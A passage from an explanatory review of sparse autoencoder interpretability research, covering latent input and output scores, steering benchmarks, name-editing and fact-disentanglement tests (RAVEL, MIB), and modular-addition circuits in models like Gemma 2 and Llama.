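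Harmfulness could still be one of several things that affect the models' decision, and something else may have outweighed it in these cases.

### Input scores and output scores

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish latents that detect something in the input from latents that drive the output. They first use a technique called the logit lens to choose 20 representative tokens for each latent. They apply the model's last step, which turns activations into a score for every token, directly to the latent's decoder direction and keep the 20 tokens with the highest scores.

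For the input score, they take up to 100 sentences on which the latent fires strongly and find the token in each where it is strongest. If $T$ is this set of tokens and $\ell$ is the representative list, then

$$S_{in} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}.$$

For the output score, they give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raise the latent by 10 times the largest strength that any latent has there. They then find the representative token that the model ranks highest, and calculate

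$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p,$$

where $r$ is the token's rank, $p$ is its probability and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is $P$ with the latent raised minus $P$ without it. Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so even a token in tenth place keeps more than 99.99 percent of its probability. In practice, the score is close to the rise in probability.

Two latents from Gemma 2 show the difference:

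| Representative tokens | Layer | Input score | Output score | Effect of raising the latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| forms of "primary" | 8 | 0.82 | 0.000005 | little at first, then "school" over and over |
| forms of "hair" | 22 | 0 | 0.81 | fluent sentences that mention hair |

The researchers took 100 random latents from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Most had an input score or an output score near zero, or both. Input scores were high in the first half of the network and output scores were high in the last third, while latents in between tended to score low on both. A few latents scored high on both, but these were often awkward to steer with. For example, raising a latent for "contact" made the model write "lenses" repeatedly.

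The input and output scores measure less than their names suggest. "School" often follows "primary", so the model behaved as if it had just read "primary". The model can evidently use that latent, but the latent's output score is almost zero because the score counts only "primary" and similar tokens. Similarly, a latent that fired on every opening parenthesis and promoted variable names would track an input category perfectly but have an input score of zero. Low scores therefore don't show that a latent has no category or that the model doesn't use it.

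### What selecting by output score does to steering

The output score is more useful for choosing latents to steer with. Arad and colleagues counted how many representative tokens appeared in 20-token continuations. The average rose from about 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4 when they kept only latents with an output score of at least 0.9. Keeping random subsets of the same size made no significant difference, so the improvement wasn't just due to using fewer latents. But this test is partly circular, because the output score and the success measure use the same 20 tokens.

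AxBench gives a more independent check because a language model judges whether the text contains the concept, reads fluently and follows the instructions. The table shows combined scores for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latents, as first reported by Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE latents, repeated without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
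| SAE latents with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The two- to threefold improvement that Arad and colleagues describe is relative to the original benchmark results. Compared with the score from their own unfiltered run, the filtered score was 1.9 times as high at layer 20 and only 1.2 times as high at layer 31. The filtered averages also leave out concepts whose latents failed the threshold, while the prompting score covers every concept. The filter helps, but a latent labeled with a concept may still be unable to produce it.

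*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also reports that choosing latents for steering only by how well their activations correlate with a behaviour is suboptimal across several tasks and steering methods.

Late layers can be harder to steer than earlier ones. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) first discards latents that barely change the output probabilities, then measures how hard it has to push the rest. In a model with 9 billion parameters, 2.7 percent of the latents at layer 20 needed more than the strongest push tested, compared with 46 percent at layer 36.

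### Editing names with a known answer

Researchers rarely know which categories a model should use for ordinary text. Tasks with known rules avoid this problem. For example, *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024) found latents with clear meanings in models trained on artificial languages, but changing those latents didn't have the intended effects.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, used a task that earlier researchers had traced through GPT-2 Small. The model has to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with the name that appears only once. The three attributes that matter are the repeated name, the other name and which of them comes first.

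The researchers built a reference dictionary from labelled prompts. The direction for "the other name is Mary" is the average activation over all such prompts, minus the average over all prompts. To change Mary to Anna, they subtract Mary's direction and add Anna's:

$$x_{\text{edited}} = x - u_{\text{Mary}} + u_{\text{Anna}}.$$

For every attribute they edited, more than 80 percent of the time this gave the same next token as replacing the whole activation. So the activations do contain these attributes in a form that one exchange can edit and that a good SAE could in principle find.

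SAEs trained on text from this task could change which name came first, and to a small extent the other name, but only by changing more latents, up to six in the tests shown. SAEs trained on general web text often needed to change 32 or more. The web-text SAEs did about as well as SAEs with fixed random decoder directions, although the random ones had the advantage of being trained on text from the task. The researchers didn't tune any of these SAEs exhaustively, so better-tuned ones might perform better.

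The labels carried some information about what the model uses. Makelov and colleagues labeled each latent with the description that had the highest F1 score, for example "the other name is Mary". In the SAEs trained on the task, keeping only latents with an F1 of at least 0.6 often preserved much of the model's performance, and removing those latents destroyed much of it.

Some attributes had no corresponding latents even though the model used them. At one attention head, the repeated name and the other name had similar effects on the output. Across a wide range of training settings, the SAEs learned latents for many of the other names but few for the repeated ones. The directions for repeated names were slightly shorter, and shrinking the directions for the other names caused more latents for repeated names to appear. A small difference in length can therefore keep an SAE from learning latents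 for a category the model uses.

### Changing one fact without changing others

If the model has separate categories for a city's continent and its language, it should be possible to change one without changing the other. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark that tests this idea on cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Shafran and colleagues later used it for their mixtures.

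Suppose a method claims to have found the part of the activation that holds the continent. The researchers give the model "Paris is in the continent of" and exchange that part for its value from a sentence about Tokyo. The answer should change to "Asia". They make the same exchange on "People in Paris speak", where the answer should still be "French". A method's score is

$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{Cause} + \text{Iso}),$$

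where Cause is the share of prompts on which the target attribute changes correctly, and Iso is the share on which the other attributes stay the same.

Changing nothing would score about 50 percent, with a Cause score near 0 and an Iso score near 100, because the benchmark generally uses facts the model gets right. On Llama 2 7B, the best method scored 60.1 percent on new entities and 65.6 percent on new prompts. This method learned its directions from examples of correct exchanges, including examples where other attributes had to stay the same. SAE latents scored 48.6 and 46.8 percent, respectively, slightly worse than changing nothing.

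Part of this failure may come from reconstruction error, which can damage other information about the city. Huang and colleagues warn that a less accurate SAE makes the test less faithful to the model. Their SAE was also small by current standards, with 16,384 latents.

None of the five supervised methods could fully separate a city's country from its language, though language and continent were separable. The cause may be the model itself, if it stores "France" and "French" so close together that no method could change only one. In that case, "country" and "language" would both accurately name what the activations contain, but the model could not use them separately.

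*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on newer models and added other known variables. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B gave the expected answer after an exchange, averaged over layers. For every column except the last, the researchers used examples of correct exchanges to learn or select the parts to exchange.

| Variable | Learned directions | Single neurons | SAE latents | Whole activation |
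|---|---|---|---|---|
| City's continent | 75% | 68% | 64% | 53% |
| City's country | 58% | 53% | 50% | 47% |
| City's language | 63% | 58% | 55% | 47% |
| Position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question | 74% | 69% | 55% | 47% |
| Whether an addition needs a carry | 54% | 47% | 38% | 35% |

SAE latents did no better than neurons in any row, even though SAEs were meant to address the problem of polysemantic neurons. Learned directions did better than latents, which shows that the activations contain usable information that selecting latents from a ready-made dictionary fails to isolate.

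The carry in addition is a category that people can define exactly but a model may not use. In 17 + 25, the 7 and the 5 produce a carry. If the model stores the carry as a separate variable, replacing its value with the one from 30 + 47, which has no carry, should change the answer from 42 to 32. This replacement worked no better than chance in Gemma 2 2B and showed only faint signs of success in Llama.

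Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may have no carry variable at all. A latent could still fire on exactly the sums that need a carry, because the digits determine which sums those are. The models may instead store the carry in a form these methods can't isolate. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that methods with nonlinear steps substantially improved results on the benchmark's known-variable tests, so a low score doesn't prove that a variable is missing.

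### Features that are steps in a computation

Even a carry is a property that an input either has or lacks, but some parts of a network may be steps in a calculation that don't correspond to any natural property of the input. The best-understood example is a small network trained on modular addition, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so that 9 + 5 is 2 on a 12-hour clock.

In a simplified version of what the network does, it turns each number $a$ into an angle $\theta_a$ of 30 degrees times $a$, and stores the angle's cosine and sine. It then combines two numbers using the rule

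$$\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b) = \cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b,$$

along with the matching rule for the sine. For 9 and 5, the angles are 270 and 150 degrees. The combined cosine is 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the combined sine is 0.87. These belong to an angle of 60 degrees, which is 2 on the clock.

The rule requires multiplication, but the network's layers mostly add numbers and apply simple bends such as ReLU. One proposed explanation is that it approximates two squares and subtracts them:

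$$uv = \frac{(u+v)^2 - (u-v)^2}{4}.$$

Suppose one unit computes $(u+v)^2$, where $u$ is the cosine for the first number and $v$ is the cosine for the second. Its strengths look like this:

| Numbers | Sum on the clock | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 6 and 6 | 0 | 4 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 5 and 7 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 and 8 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 and 9 | 0 | 0 |

The unit computes half of a multiplication, and it is correct on every row. Anyone who looked only at the strongest examples would probably name it "sums close to 0". A test of recall based on that name would count the unit's correct output for 3 and 9 as a miss, and a test of precision might count its correct output for 1 and 1 as a false firing.

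A name based on this unit's inputs leaves out the unit that computes $(u-v)^2$, the subtraction of the two units' outputs that gives the product, and the later step that combines this product with the product of the sines. Even a complete list of how strongly the unit activates on each input wouldn't show these things, because they depend on how the rest of the network uses those activations.

Changing the activations can test the explanation directly. If the explanation is right, turning the angle for 9 forward by 30 degrees should change the answer to 9 + 5 from 2 to 3. Like smooth steering along a manifold, this tests whether the output changes with the represented quantity.

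Categories can still help researchers study such a network. Sorting its 144 possible pairs by their answers gives 12 groups of 12, and a researcher could check each group for mistakes. The network's final outputs are categories of this kind, one for each answer. But the groups don't explain how mistakes arise. If the network stored the wrong angle for 9, it could get all 23 pairs containing 9 wrong, and those pairs are spread across all 12 groups.

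It is less clear how far this argument applies to language models, because researchers have identified exact steps like these only in small networks trained on narrow mathematical tasks. Even for modular addition, a later analysis replaced the account based on squares with one in which the units together approximate an integral.

Hoang and colleagues looked for something similar in Gemma 2 2B. They distinguish latents tied to fixed information, such as a city's country, from latents that support an operation on whatever the prompt contains. In one task, the model reads a sequence of random words and has to repeat the word that followed the same sequence earlier. A latent that helps with this should promote "enlarged" in one prompt and a different word in another.

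Researchers removed each latent in many contexts and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. Very few latents changed the scores in the same direction every time. The changes more often varied along a few directions for latents involved in the city task, and were mostly scattered for those involved in copying and following rules. A latent can therefore do the same job each time without promoting any particular concept.

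The comparison is uneven because the copying task yielded only four or five latents per SAE, while the city task yielded between 2,828 and 12,900, and the researchers used different methods to select them. Scattered effects could also come from a latent that mixes several unrelated things. A more direct test would remove a latent and measure the change in the score of the word the model should copy. If the latent supports copying, that score should fall in every prompt, even though the word is different each time.
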